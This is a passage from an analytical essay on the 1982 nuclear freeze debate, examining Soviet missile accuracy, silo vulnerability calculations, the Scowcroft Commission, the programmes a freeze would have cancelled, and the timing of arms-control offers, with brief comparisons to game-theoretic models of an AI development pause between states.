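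If there is a surplus, the date of a freeze affects how the two sides share it. B can make up for a date that favours it with a concession on something else. Coe and Vaynman's model includes such a concession, in which the state that agrees not to arm gets a better settlement of the underlying dispute. In the example where r is 2, A is short by 1 a year, and B could easily cover that from a gain of 5 plus its own savings. The remaining difficulty is whether A can trust B to keep making the concession.

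A very large r can outweigh everything else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, or pause. The value of winning safely is set at 1, and the harm from losing control of the AI can exceed 1 because it would fall on both states. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Both states race if the harm is low, but if it is high enough, both prefer to pause and the one that is behind regards racing as suicidal.

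The incentive to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, which is also when the date of a freeze is most likely to decide who leads. A small gap with an alternating lead therefore creates both problems. The model cannot be used to determine which situation the world is in, because the harm from losing control is an input, and governments' estimates of it may differ by orders of magnitude.

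### When the trailing side should still refuse

A frozen lead may be worth more to B than a passing one of the same size. Francis Hoeber, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, opposed Kissinger's view of the 1972 agreement on these grounds. In *SALT I*, Hoeber (1972) argued that a Soviet superiority written into a treaty was an unacceptable basis for American foreign policy, because it could weaken allies' will to support American positions. Withdrawing would also be hard, since it would signal a crisis to the world. In the model, v is higher inside a treaty than outside one, and D is likely to last longer than the text provides. Both points favour refusal, although their weight depends on how much allies attend to weapons totals.

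A lead also matters less when both sides are heavily armed. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, modelled two equal states that accumulate weapons over many periods. In one outcome, they stop building at the first level where a sudden burst of new weapons would not give either state enough advantage to be worthwhile. If two countries are already past that level, v is close to zero and a badly timed freeze does almost no harm. Freeze supporters believed that the superpowers had passed that level long ago.

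B might also cheat. Coe and Vaynman place the work of George Downs and David Rocke (1990) among studies that assume monitoring may miss some cheating and look for the best way to verify an agreement. Their own explanation for the rarity of arms control is that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other's military secrets. A trailing state has more to fear from cheating, because the leader's secret programme would widen a gap that the trailing state has promised not to close. If nobody can monitor the freeze well enough, A cannot count on the gap staying at 5.

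A freeze can also become harder to keep over time, which gives the leader reason to worry. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two AI powers stop improving their models but keep installing chips. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer spread as the gap closes. After 24 months the capability gap is the same, but the follower has so much more computing power that it would close the gap in 5.74 months if it secretly restarted.

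The leader therefore has less and less time to detect a restart and respond, and deterring one takes more and more monitoring. After month 18.9 in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8. The scenario is illustrative and its payoffs are assumed, so the exact months mean little, but the mechanism does not depend on them. A freeze that stops new models but not new chips preserves the size of a lead while making it easier to overturn.

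A nuclear freeze on Forsberg's terms would have largely closed this route because it also covered production. The value of the Soviet lead in 1982 depended more on whether the new Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos.

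## Could the new Soviet missiles do what the objection assumed?

American intelligence thought they could. The CIA issued an estimate on 23 March 1982, eight days before Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had a margin of superiority. According to the passage Podvig quotes, a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads aimed at each Minuteman silo would destroy about 75 to 80 per cent of the silos, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Soviet documents that became public after the Cold War suggest 50 to 60 per cent. Either way, the United States would have kept thousands of warheads on submarines and bombers.

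### The window of vulnerability

In the usual version of the "window of vulnerability", the Soviet Union would destroy the American ICBMs and keep enough missiles in reserve to deter retaliation. Podvig cites a 1981 account of the debate in which 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs could destroy about 90 per cent of the American ones. The surviving American submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos and the bombers were too slow, so the United States could reply quickly only by attacking Soviet cities, and it would lose its own cities in return.

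Many believers in the window, without necessarily expecting an attack, thought that Soviet leaders who expected to come out ahead in such an exchange would take more risks elsewhere, such as trying to extend their influence abroad. The window would open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union had enough accurate missiles, and close later in the decade, when the United States fielded the MX and Trident II. On this view, a freeze would have kept the window open as long as the agreement lasted.

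Sceptics doubted the scenario even if the missiles worked. Robert Soule, who wrote the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), pointed out that the United States could lose every ICBM and still have enough weapons to attack Soviet conventional forces or isolated economic targets as well as cities. The president would therefore have had options besides attacking Soviet cities or doing nothing. Americans would also not have seen the attack as limited. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for Congress, estimated that fallout from an attack on silos would kill between 2 million and 20 million people.

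### The silo calculation

A silo is most vulnerable to the shock wave of a nuclear explosion. Engineers rate its hardness by the pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure, and most analysts put the Minuteman silos at up to 2,000 psi. According to *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983), a half-megaton warhead, like those on the most accurate Soviet missiles, produces 2,000 psi out to about 300 metres. The warhead has to explode within that distance, called its lethal radius (R), to destroy the silo.

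Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the average point of impact within which half the warheads fall. If the misses scatter randomly around the silo, the chance that one warhead lands close enough to destroy it is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

When R equals the CEP, P is 50 per cent by definition. Two warheads that succeed or fail independently destroy the silo with probability 1 − (1 − P)².

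The yield of the warhead and the hardness of the silo enter the formula through R. Close to an explosion, the pressure rises in proportion to the yield and falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so

R ≈ 300 metres × (Y/0.5 × 2,000/H)^(1/3),

where Y is the yield in megatons and H is the hardness in psi. The cube root makes accuracy far more important than yield. Halving the CEP raises the chance of success as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

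American analysts put the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles at around 250 metres. R/CEP is then 1.2 and its square is 1.44, so the silo's chance of surviving one warhead is 0.5 to the power 1.44, or 0.37. One warhead therefore has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and two have an 86 per cent chance. Soviet test data give a CEP of about 370 metres for the improved SS-18. At that CEP, the square of R/CEP is 0.66, and the chance of destroying the silo falls to 37 per cent with one warhead and 60 per cent with two.

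Some missiles also fail in flight, so P has to be multiplied by the missile's reliability:

| CEP | Reliability | One warhead | Two warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 100% | 63% | 86% |
| 250 m | 85% | 54% | 79% |
| 250 m | 75% | 47% | 72% |
| 370 m | 100% | 37% | 60% |
| 370 m | 85% | 31% | 53% |
| 370 m | 75% | 27% | 47% |

The row for 250 metres and 85 per cent comes close to the official American figures. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982–92* (1983) gives the same 75 to 80 per cent for two warheads and adds 50 to 60 per cent for one. Raising only the CEP, to 370 metres, lowers the result for two warheads from 79 to 53 per cent, so about 475 of 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive instead of about 215.

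Bunn and Tsipis thought 75 per cent a more plausible reliability for Soviet missiles. That gave two warheads a 72 per cent chance of destroying a silo even at a CEP of 250 metres, which agreed with the 70 to 75 per cent that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were citing in 1983. They also listed other uncertainties a Soviet planner would face, including bias, an error that many warheads share. If Soviet maps put a whole missile field 20 metres south of its true position, every warhead aimed at that field would land 20 metres off. Random errors average out over 2,000 warheads, but a shared error does not, and the attacker gets only one try. Bias below about 100 metres hardly matters against a 2,000 psi silo, but Bunn and Tsipis thought a planner could not rule out a larger one.

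Flight tests could not settle the question because each missile cost more than $10 million and both countries tested sparingly. The United States typically flew a new ICBM 25 to 30 times at the start of its deployment and five to ten times a year afterwards. The first warhead's explosion could also destroy or deflect the next one to arrive, an effect called fratricide. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles.

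### What the Soviet records show

Podvig's evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, which are now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. They contain copies of official documents and notes that Kataev made at the time, including the technical characteristics of each missile and the results of some flight tests. The accuracy figures differ widely from the American ones:

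| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed versions, 1974–75 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

Podvig traces the American error to two events. In 1976 a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenged the intelligence agencies' accuracy figures, and later estimates moved towards the panel's view. Then in October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing the improved missiles. American analysts apparently mistook them for a more advanced generation, which had not been expected until the early or mid-1980s, and assigned them the accuracy forecast for that generation.

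When Podvig put the Soviet figures into a model like the one above, the Soviet force did not reach the level that American intelligence had reported for the early 1980s until 1991, and then only barely. The Soviet Union had begun to field more accurate missiles in 1988.

Podvig's assumptions favoured the attacker. He took Minuteman silos to withstand 1,500 psi instead of 2,000, assumed 85 per cent reliability and left out fratricide. With those values and a CEP of 370 metres, the formula gives two warheads a 59 per cent chance of destroying a silo. A reader of Podvig's website noted that the model still had about 60 per cent of the silos destroyed, and asked whether the Soviet Union could have aimed three warheads at each. The reply on the site was that a third warhead would not have raised the figure to 90 per cent. On Podvig's assumptions it would have raised it to about 74 per cent, before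 any allowance for fratricide. His statement that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force is therefore too strong on his own numbers. The records show that the Soviet Union could have destroyed perhaps half to three-fifths of the silos, with wide uncertainty.

The Soviet Union tested the missiles over about 6,300 kilometres, while a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. Podvig lacked the details needed to correct for this, but errors usually grow with distance, so the CEP in an attack would probably have been larger. The Soviet documents also give maximum error instead of CEP, so Podvig divided by 2.3 to estimate the CEP. To get 250 metres instead of 370, he would have had to divide by about 3.4. As a check, a plot of individual impacts from the SS-17 tests shows a CEP of about 400 metres.

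Almost all of this evidence comes from one official's collection, which is a weakness, though Kataev had less reason to distort technical tables than accounts of Soviet motives. Some American evidence also supports it. Podvig, citing a history of American intelligence by John Prados, reports that in 1985 analysts raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390.

The Soviet Union had a way to make its missiles more accurate. Between 1978 and 1980 it flight-tested a warhead that steered itself towards the target by radar, then shelved the project for four years. Podvig argues that a government set on destroying American silos probably would not have shelved it.

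### Soviet silos

American analysts also overestimated how well the Soviet Union had protected its missiles. They estimated that Soviet silos could withstand 5,000 psi, and in some cases 15,000 to 25,000. According to Kataev's papers, the hardest could withstand 1,500 psi, and only 334 of the 1,398 silos reached that level in 1979. Another 580, mostly holding missiles designed in the 1960s, could withstand no more than 150 psi.

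This affected how many missiles each side would have left after an attack. In 1978 American intelligence estimated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, and projected that by 1988 as few as 17 American ICBMs might survive a Soviet one. Podvig estimates that only about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived in 1979, and that the number would have fallen as the United States improved its warheads. If he is right, an American first strike could have destroyed nearly four-fifths of the Soviet ICBMs, a larger share than a Soviet strike could have destroyed of the American ones. Losing its ICBMs would also have hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States, because they carried most of its warheads.

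### What could be known in 1982

An American official in 1982 could not have seen the Soviet test results and had good reason to believe the intelligence estimate. The estimate was wrong about the missiles' accuracy, but its conclusions followed from its assumptions, since Podvig's simple model gives the same answers when it uses the American figures.

The result depended heavily on the CEP, however, and this was already public. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office calculated that Soviet missiles with a CEP of 1,200 to 1,500 feet (370 to 460 metres) could probably destroy no more than 40 to 60 per cent of American ICBMs. At 600 feet (about 180 metres) they could destroy over 90 per cent, though with a 5 per cent chance of destroying only 75 per cent. The low estimate is close to what the Soviet records imply. The same paper estimated that the existing Minuteman force could also destroy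 40 to 60 per cent of Soviet ICBMs in a first strike.

The Defense Department gave the public a simpler account. Its booklet *Soviet Military Power* said the Soviet missiles could destroy "a large percentage" of American ICBM launchers using only some of them, according to a December 1981 article of the same name in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. The magazine noted the irony that the booklet came out just as the administration decided to put the MX into existing silos.

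Officials also knew that the Soviet Union could not destroy the other two parts of the triad. In the February 1983 estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence reported that Soviet forces could find American missile submarines in the open ocean only by chance, and that an attack was unlikely to destroy most of the bombers on alert. He expected little change in either within ten years, although analysts disagreed about how much to worry about Soviet research into detecting submarines.

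### The whole force

In January 1983 Reagan appointed a bipartisan panel to decide what to do about American ICBMs. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), usually known as the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, the retired general Brent Scowcroft, reported in April. Its description of the two forces is the fullest official comparison from the time of the freeze debate:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
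|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,047 | nearly 1,400 |
| ICBM warheads | about 2,150 | over 5,000 |
| Missile submarines | 34 | 62 |
| Submarine missiles | 568 | 950 |
| Submarine warheads | about 5,000 | almost 2,000 |
| Bombers | about 330 | about 150 |

The American submarines were quieter, and the American bombers were more capable and had just begun receiving long-range cruise missiles. The commission saw the submarine gap narrowing because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines at four times the American rate. The lead in total warheads that freeze supporters relied on was also disappearing. *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (Cavaiola and Dombey, 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, counted about 8,800 American strategic warheads and about 9,000 Soviet ones.

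Cavaiola and Dombey also estimated that, with enough warning to put its forces on alert, the United States would have had about 6,000 usable warheads left after a Soviet attack, 1,400 of them able to destroy hardened targets. In the intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union uses about 3,000 warheads in such an attack and keeps more than 4,000 for other targets. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, but together they suggest that the United States could have had more warheads left than the Soviet Union. The window argument then depends on how quickly the American warheads could reach Soviet silos, since many were on bombers.

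The commission thought the Soviet Union could probably destroy "almost all" of the silos, a stronger claim than the intelligence agencies made. But it insisted on judging the parts of the triad together, because an attack on one part would give warning to another. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases in minutes, while ICBMs took about half an hour to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union timed all the warheads to explode together, the United States would detect the ICBM launches and most alert bombers would take off in time. If it launched all the missiles together, the bomber bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, and Soviet planners could not count on the United States keeping its missiles in their silos during that interval.

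The commission recommended returning to Reagan's earlier plan for 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos and designing a small single-warhead ICBM, which would be a less tempting target. Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April 1983, according to a State Department note. Podvig credits the commission with ending concern about the window of vulnerability. But according to a 1983 article from Harvard's Belfer Center, the commission mainly wanted a political compromise on the MX, whereas earlier panels had looked for a technical solution to silo vulnerability. That interpretation fits the return to a plan that left the MX exposed, though the argument about warning does not depend on the commission's motives.

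### Did perceived inferiority matter?

Senator Jackson, whose resolution Reagan preferred to the freeze, repudiated Reagan's claim of Soviet superiority, according to the Texas Observer. The day after the news conference, Burt said on television that the president had meant "the Soviets have the momentum and we are worried about the trends," according to Time. This changed the claim from one about the level of the two forces to one about where they were heading. The Pentagon itself had rated the two sides roughly equal a year earlier.

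A more careful argument for worry is that a lead can have political effects even if nobody could use it in a war. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces conceded that a nuclear imbalance, unless massive, would mean little if it were unconnected to other relations between states. But it argued that Soviet leaders' assessment of the trends affected how vigorously they used their power. It regarded the Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets, which the United States could not match, as a weakness in deterrence. In July 1983, Air & Space Forces Magazine praised the commission's report for moving the debate from silos to the political instability that such an imbalance might cause.

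Kissinger, who served as a senior counsellor to the commission, came to share this concern during the 1970s. In 1974, just after arms control talks in Moscow, he dismissed strategic superiority as meaningless. By 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable and worried about the prospect of Soviet superiority. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), which favours strong nuclear forces, republished a 1982 account of his change of mind because it considers the lesson still relevant.

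The weak point in this argument is that the commission defined deterrence as "the set of beliefs in the minds of the Soviet leaders", and those leaders had access to their own test results. Soviet military planners put the accuracy of the improved missiles at 350 to 400 metres. A false American belief in Soviet superiority could have made Washington or its allies more timid, but it gave Moscow less reason to be bold than the commission supposed. The February 1983 intelligence estimate also described Soviet leaders as believing that either side could devastate the other after absorbing an attack, though it added that they were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

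Interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, including Kataev, support the view that Moscow did not feel superior. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, virtually all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Satellite photographs showed that American silos were relatively poorly protected and close together, and the high command concluded that missiles in such silos were meant for striking first. The officials were speaking after the Cold War and had some reason to describe their side as defensive. But if they remembered correctly, Moscow would probably have seen the MX, which put ten accurate warheads in one such silo, as more evidence that the United States intended to strike first.

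## Which programmes on each side would a freeze have cancelled?

Opponents of the freeze pointed mainly to the American weapons it would have stopped, but the Soviet Union was also developing a new generation. In February 1983 the Director of Central Intelligence knew of more than 30 new Soviet strategic systems at various stages of development, and reported that Moscow fielded a major improvement to its main missiles about every five years.

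The American losses were easy to price. Lowenthal and Freedman estimated that a freeze would affect at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion Reagan had requested for strategic forces in fiscal 1983. It would have suspended his plans for bombers, submarines and the MX, but not his improvements to command and communications. Nobody in Washington could put a price on the Soviet losses, but the main programmes are now known well enough to compare:

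| Programme | Status in 1982 | First fielded | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| MX, ten-warhead ICBM | In development, no agreed base | 1986 | 50 |
| Trident II, submarine missile | In development | 1990 | About 4,000 warheads expected |
| B-1B bomber | Ordered in October 1981 | 1986 | 100 |
| Stealth bomber (B-2) | In secret development | 1993 | 21, of 132 planned |
| Air-launched cruise missile | Entering service | 1982 | On about 120 bombers by late 1986 |
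| Sea-launched cruise missile, nuclear | In development | 1984 | About 100 by January 1986 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | In development | 1983 | 128 by the end of 1985, of 464 planned |
| Pershing II, based in West Germany | In development | 1983 | 108 |
| **Soviet Union** | | | |
| SS-25, mobile single-warhead ICBM | In development since 1977 | 1985 | 288 by 1990 |
| SS-24, ten-warhead ICBM in silos and on trains | Beginning flight tests | 1987–88 | 89 by 1990 |
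| More accurate SS-18 | Not yet approved | 1988 | 58 by 1990 |
| Typhoon submarine and its new missile | First submarine testing | 1983 | 6 submarines |
| Delta IV submarine and its new missile | Missile not yet in flight tests | 1986 | 7 submarines |
| Tu-160 bomber | In flight tests | 1987 | Fewer than 40 |
| Bear H bomber with cruise missiles | In development | 1984 | 40 by early 1986 |

Podvig is the source for the Soviet ICBMs. Most of the counts for 1985 and 1986 come from *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues in the 1986 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

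Both pipelines turned out smaller than they had first looked. Carter had planned 200 MX missiles, but in 1985 Congress limited the force to 50 unless the president could find a safer base for more. The Director of Central Intelligence projected that, without a treaty, the Soviet Union would have 13,000 to 21,000 ballistic missile warheads by the early 1990s, up from 7,300 at the end of 1982. But Soviet ICBMs, which carried most of these warheads, had only slightly more of them in 1988 than in 1982.

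### Counterforce and survivability

Most of the American programmes would have added weapons able to destroy silos. Feiveson and von Hippel, in *The freeze and the counterforce race* (1983), counted more than 10,000 planned American warheads that could each be expected to destroy a silo. Several thousand of these were for cruise missiles, which take hours to arrive and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. The fast warheads were the 1,000 planned for the MX, the thousands planned for Trident II, and those on the 108 Pershing IIs, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within ten minutes.

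The Soviet pipeline also included counterforce weapons. The 1988 version of the SS-18 had a CEP of 220 metres and a more powerful warhead than its predecessor. By the silo formula used earlier, one of its warheads had an 83 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo if the missile worked, compared with 37 per cent for the older version. The silo-based SS-24 was equally accurate. By 1990 the new SS-18s and the SS-24s together carried 1,470 warheads, compared with 500 on the MX.

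The Soviet Union did not decide to develop these missiles until 1983. They eventually raised its counterforce capability to the level that American intelligence had reported for the early 1980s. A freeze in 1982 would therefore have prevented the Soviet Union from acquiring the ability Reagan thought it already had, for as long as the freeze lasted.

Judging by the plans of 1982, the United States would still have given up more counterforce in a freeze than the Soviet Union, because Trident II alone was expected to carry about 4,000 warheads. The American warheads would also have had more valuable targets, because most Soviet warheads were on ICBMs. The difference looks smaller if one counts only weapons in service by 1990, when Trident II was just arriving.

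The Soviet Union would have given up more survivability. It had no mobile ICBMs in regular service in 1982 and 321 by 1990, nearly a quarter of its ICBM force. The Delta IV submarine's missile could also reach the whole United States without the submarine sailing several hundred kilometres out into the Greenland Sea.

American officials said their new missiles were meant to survive too. Robert Dean of the State Department told the Federation of American Scientists hearings that this was the fundamental reason for the MX and Trident II. Frank von Hippel, who was questioning him, answered that the main difference between Trident I and Trident II was the ability to destroy silos. Dean said Trident II also had a longer range. But the admiral in charge of the Navy's nuclear programmes had already said the Navy was not asking for the missile for its range, because Trident I had "a very comfortable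 range". The MX went into existing silos. The American missile best designed to survive was a small mobile ICBM, nicknamed Midgetman, which grew out of the Scowcroft Commission's 1983 advice. A freeze would have ruled it out, but it never entered service anyway.

### The case for stopping counterforce on both sides

Feiveson and von Hippel, both researchers at Princeton, thought a freeze was in each country's interest because these weapons threaten missiles in their silos. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its missiles this way has reason to launch them as soon as its radars report an attack, or to strike first. In a 1980 report to Congress, the Carter administration had described launching on warning as perhaps the cheapest Soviet response to the new American weapons, and the most dangerous.

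They also doubted that the weapons could destroy the missiles an enemy had held back after striking first, which was the purpose their advocates gave for them. An enemy that had just started a nuclear war would be ready to launch the rest at the first sign of retaliation, so the American warheads would probably hit empty silos. Only an American first strike would have any chance of catching the missiles on the ground.

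Third, Feiveson and von Hippel calculated what would happen if the two forces stayed as they were. The Soviet Union would have to use two large warheads on each Minuteman silo to destroy between one and three mostly smaller ones. American forces would have about 2,000 equivalent megatons left afterwards if they were already on alert, and more than 1,000 if the attack came as a complete surprise. The Defense Department had estimated in the late 1960s that 200 equivalent megatons would destroy 72 per cent of Soviet industry. They concluded that, because neither side could gain by striking first, another round of counterforce weapons would be either futile or threatening enough to provoke desperate measures.

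The argument is strong on the American side and weaker on the Soviet one. Feiveson and von Hippel assumed that a larger share of Soviet than of American ICBMs might survive a first strike, but they relied on American estimates that overrated the protection of Soviet silos. A freeze in 1982 would have left most Soviet warheads in vulnerable silos and cancelled the mobile missiles that later eased the problem. Soviet leaders might then have been more inclined to launch on warning. This counts against the lock-in objection, because a freeze would have made a Soviet weakness permanent.

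American officials also wanted counterforce weapons to protect allies. Dean told the hearings that if Soviet leaders doubted the United States could carry out its promise to use nuclear weapons to defend Europe, "all of our protestations really don't mean a great deal". A freeze would also have been most one-sided in Europe. According to the National Academies, critics counted some 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles able to strike American allies and no comparable American ones. The Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile were meant to fill that gap. Supporters replied that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers, which meant that allies would have to accept the imbalance in intermediate-range missiles.

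### Defences outside the freeze

The critics' best further argument was that Forsberg's proposal did not cover non-nuclear air defences and anti-submarine weapons. They paired each cancelled American weapon with a Soviet programme that would continue. The United States would have no new bomber while Soviet air defences improved, and no Trident II while the Soviet Union looked for better ways to find submarines. In the model of two rival cycles, a freeze holds the gap between the two sides constant, but if the critics were right, the gap would have widened every year.

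The 1983 intelligence estimate partly supports this. It forecast extensive Soviet deployment of a new surface-to-air missile, the SA-10, and of fighters able to attack low-flying aircraft, followed by a radar aircraft in late 1983 or early 1984. Existing US bombers would face a growing risk at low altitude, and cruise missiles a somewhat smaller one. The agencies disagreed about how much this mattered. The Army's intelligence chief thought the estimate substantially understated Soviet defences, while the State Department's intelligence bureau thought that nothing the Soviet Union could deploy in the 1980s would significantly affect the nuclear relationship.

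The threat to submarines was more remote. The Soviet programme to detect them from space was much larger than American analysts had believed, and they could not rule out a breakthrough. Even then, they saw no realistic prospect that the Soviet Union could track a substantial part of the American missile submarine force at once before the early 1990s, though they were less confident about later years. The critics' argument was therefore weak for a five-year freeze but considerably stronger for a fifteen-year one.

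Paul Warnke, formerly Carter's chief arms negotiator, told the hearings that he saw no challenge in the foreseeable future to American missile submarines or to bombers "equipped with air-launched cruise missiles". His reassurance about the bombers relied on a weapon that a freeze would have stopped just as it was entering service.

Feiveson and von Hippel conceded that freezing bombers and cruise missiles while air defences improved would make both sides' bombers less effective. But they argued that a deterrent can lose much of its quality and still work. A first strike needs thousands of warheads to arrive accurately and on schedule, whereas the possibility that even a few bombers might get through should deter any rational leader. They added that submarines would not be frozen. The Navy could replace old boats with quieter ones, and about half of the megatonnage on each side's submarine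 missiles could already reach the other's capital from home waters. Other supporters pointed out that bombers could still receive better jamming equipment, since it was not nuclear.

The House of Representatives dealt with the objection by changing the text of the resolution. The version it passed on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, extended the freeze to "all air defense systems designed to stop nuclear bombers" and to systems that would threaten missile submarines.

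The House text's restrictions on air defences would have mainly affected the Soviet Union, since the United States, as Dean said at the hearings, had no air defence system. Its restrictions on anti-submarine weapons would have mainly affected the United States, which had invested heavily in ocean listening systems, attack submarines and patrol aircraft. The Soviet Union normally kept only about 15 per cent of its missile submarines at sea, and these were more vulnerable than the American ones. The House text therefore answered the critics' complaint about bombers by giving up an American advantage at sea. It also created a new problem of definition, because the fighters and missiles that stop nuclear bombers also stop conventional ones.

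Another House amendment required the freeze to end if reductions did not follow within a specified period, which would have given improving defences less time to wear down a frozen force.

### How long the frozen weapons would have lasted

Opponents said American weapons would wear out first because they were older. Feiveson and von Hippel answered that most of them, including the Minuteman III and Poseidon, were "not creaking with age". Only the bombers would have a real problem, and only after decades. Leaders of the freeze campaign thought either side could maintain its forces for five to ten years without difficulty, and that 20 to 30 years was manageable.

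Later events mostly supported them. In 1985 the US Air Force began a six-year programme to keep the Minuteman silos and control centres working until the end of the century, at a cost of almost half a billion dollars. The Minuteman III is still in service in 2026, and so is the B-52H, which the Air Force received in the early 1960s. The improved SS-18 and SS-19 of 1979 were still in Russian service when Podvig published his research in 2008, and the improved SS-17 lasted until 1994. The Soviet missiles were about nine years newer than the Minuteman III, but both countries' weapons lasted far longer than the five to ten years Forsberg had in mind.

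This evidence is incomplete because both countries kept flight-testing their old missiles and making parts for them. Forsberg's freeze would have ended missile tests. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on weapons, told the hearings that warheads could go without testing but that missiles needed an occasional launch. Seals and other small parts fail in ways that ground inspection can miss. He thought engineers could replace some of the launches by firing engines on a test stand, and that civilian space rockets would make up for some of the others.

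Any loss of confidence in untested missiles would have affected both sides, and it would have undermined plans for a first strike sooner than plans for retaliation. Supporters counted this as a benefit of the test ban. The side with the older missiles might still have lost confidence earlier, so a weaker form of the critics' objection remains.

Repairs could also have improved weapons under a freeze. In the mid-1980s the Air Force replaced worn-out parts in the Minuteman II's guidance system, and the missile became 38 per cent more accurate. Under a freeze this would have looked like permitted maintenance, but it would have added to the counterforce capability that the freeze was supposed to limit. The Soviet Union could have done the same with its own missiles, and a treaty would have had to limit the performance of replacement parts.

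### When a freeze would have begun

The comparison so far assumes that weapons programmes stopped in 1982, but no treaty could have taken effect that quickly. Garwin estimated that the technical studies alone would take two years, and he wanted the two countries to do them jointly. Critics expected the talks to take several years, because negotiators would have to define permitted repairs, decide how to treat aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and agree on inspections.

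The first SALT agreement took three years to negotiate (1969 to 1972), the second took seven (1972 to 1979), and the START treaty took nine (1982 to 1991). If negotiators had begun work on a freeze in the spring of 1982, it would have taken effect in about 1985 at the pace of the first SALT agreement, 1989 at the pace of the second, and 1991 at the pace of START. Supporters thought a freeze would go faster because a complete ban needs fewer definitions than a partial one and the two sides had already settled many of its elements. Even so, the mid-1980s is an optimistic date for a freeze to have taken effect.

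By then both cycles had moved on:

| Date of freeze | New American weapons in service | New Soviet weapons in service | Main programmes still to be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1982 | 192 air-launched cruise missiles | None of those listed above | Nearly everything on both lists |
| Start of 1986 | Pershing II, all three kinds of cruise missile, first B-1Bs | First SS-25s, three Typhoons, 40 Bear H bombers | MX, Trident II, stealth bomber; SS-24, new SS-18, Delta IV missile, Tu-160 |
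| 1990 | 50 MX, 100 B-1Bs, first Trident IIs | 288 SS-25s, 89 SS-24s, 58 new SS-18s, new submarines and bombers | Most of Trident II, stealth bomber; further SS-18s and SS-25s |

A freeze at the start of 1986 would have stopped the MX eleven months before its first ten missiles became operational. In the model, a freeze is worst for a side when it is about to field a new generation, so the timing objection would have been stronger for ICBMs in 1986 than in 1982. It would have been weaker for bombers and for missiles in Europe, because the new American weapons had begun to arrive. By 1990 a freeze would have come too late to prevent many of the weapons Forsberg wanted to stop, and the complaint that it cancelled only an American generation would have made little sense.

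Some critics held both that a freeze would take years to negotiate and that it would cancel the American programme. But the longer the talks took, the more of the programme would have been finished before a freeze began. Both claims can be true only if the talks themselves would have stopped the weapons, for example because Congress refused to pay for a missile that a treaty was about to ban. That was a real possibility for the MX, which survived four votes in Congress in March 1985.

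Von Hippel suggested that the two governments avoid the delay by combining agreements that were already largely drafted, including SALT II, a complete ban on nuclear tests and an end to making nuclear material for weapons, and adding the rest later. Garwin thought they could do this in a couple of months if they had the will. But SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, so the MX and the SS-24 could both have gone ahead under this quicker version.

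In December 1983 the freeze campaign chose a different short cut. It asked Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, provided that the Soviet Union halted the same activities, and to leave the full treaty until later. A cutoff early in 1984 would have stopped the MX, the SS-24 and the SS-25 during flight testing, before either country had deployed any of them. The proposal also lost the campaign votes, because members of Congress who had supported both the general freeze resolution and the MX could no longer support both.

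## Do governments offer a freeze when their own cycle has just peaked?

The best-known offers of restraint mostly fit the model's prediction that a government will propose a halt when it has its new weapons and its rival is still waiting for its own, though some fit only loosely. A government that sincerely wanted to stop might also propose a halt then.

| Offer | Proposer's programme | Other side's programme | Result |
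|---|---|---|---|
| American freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, January 1964 | Far ahead, still installing Minuteman | New ICBMs in development | Soviet Union refused |
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Test series just finished | Large series four weeks away | United States refused, but both stopped that November |
| Soviet test halt, August 1985 | Tests for new missiles largely done, by the American account | Tests for Trident II still to come | United States refused; Soviet Union stopped alone for 18 months |
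| Soviet freeze on SS-20s in Europe, March 1982 | 300 SS-20s in the field | First missiles due in late 1983 | United States refused |
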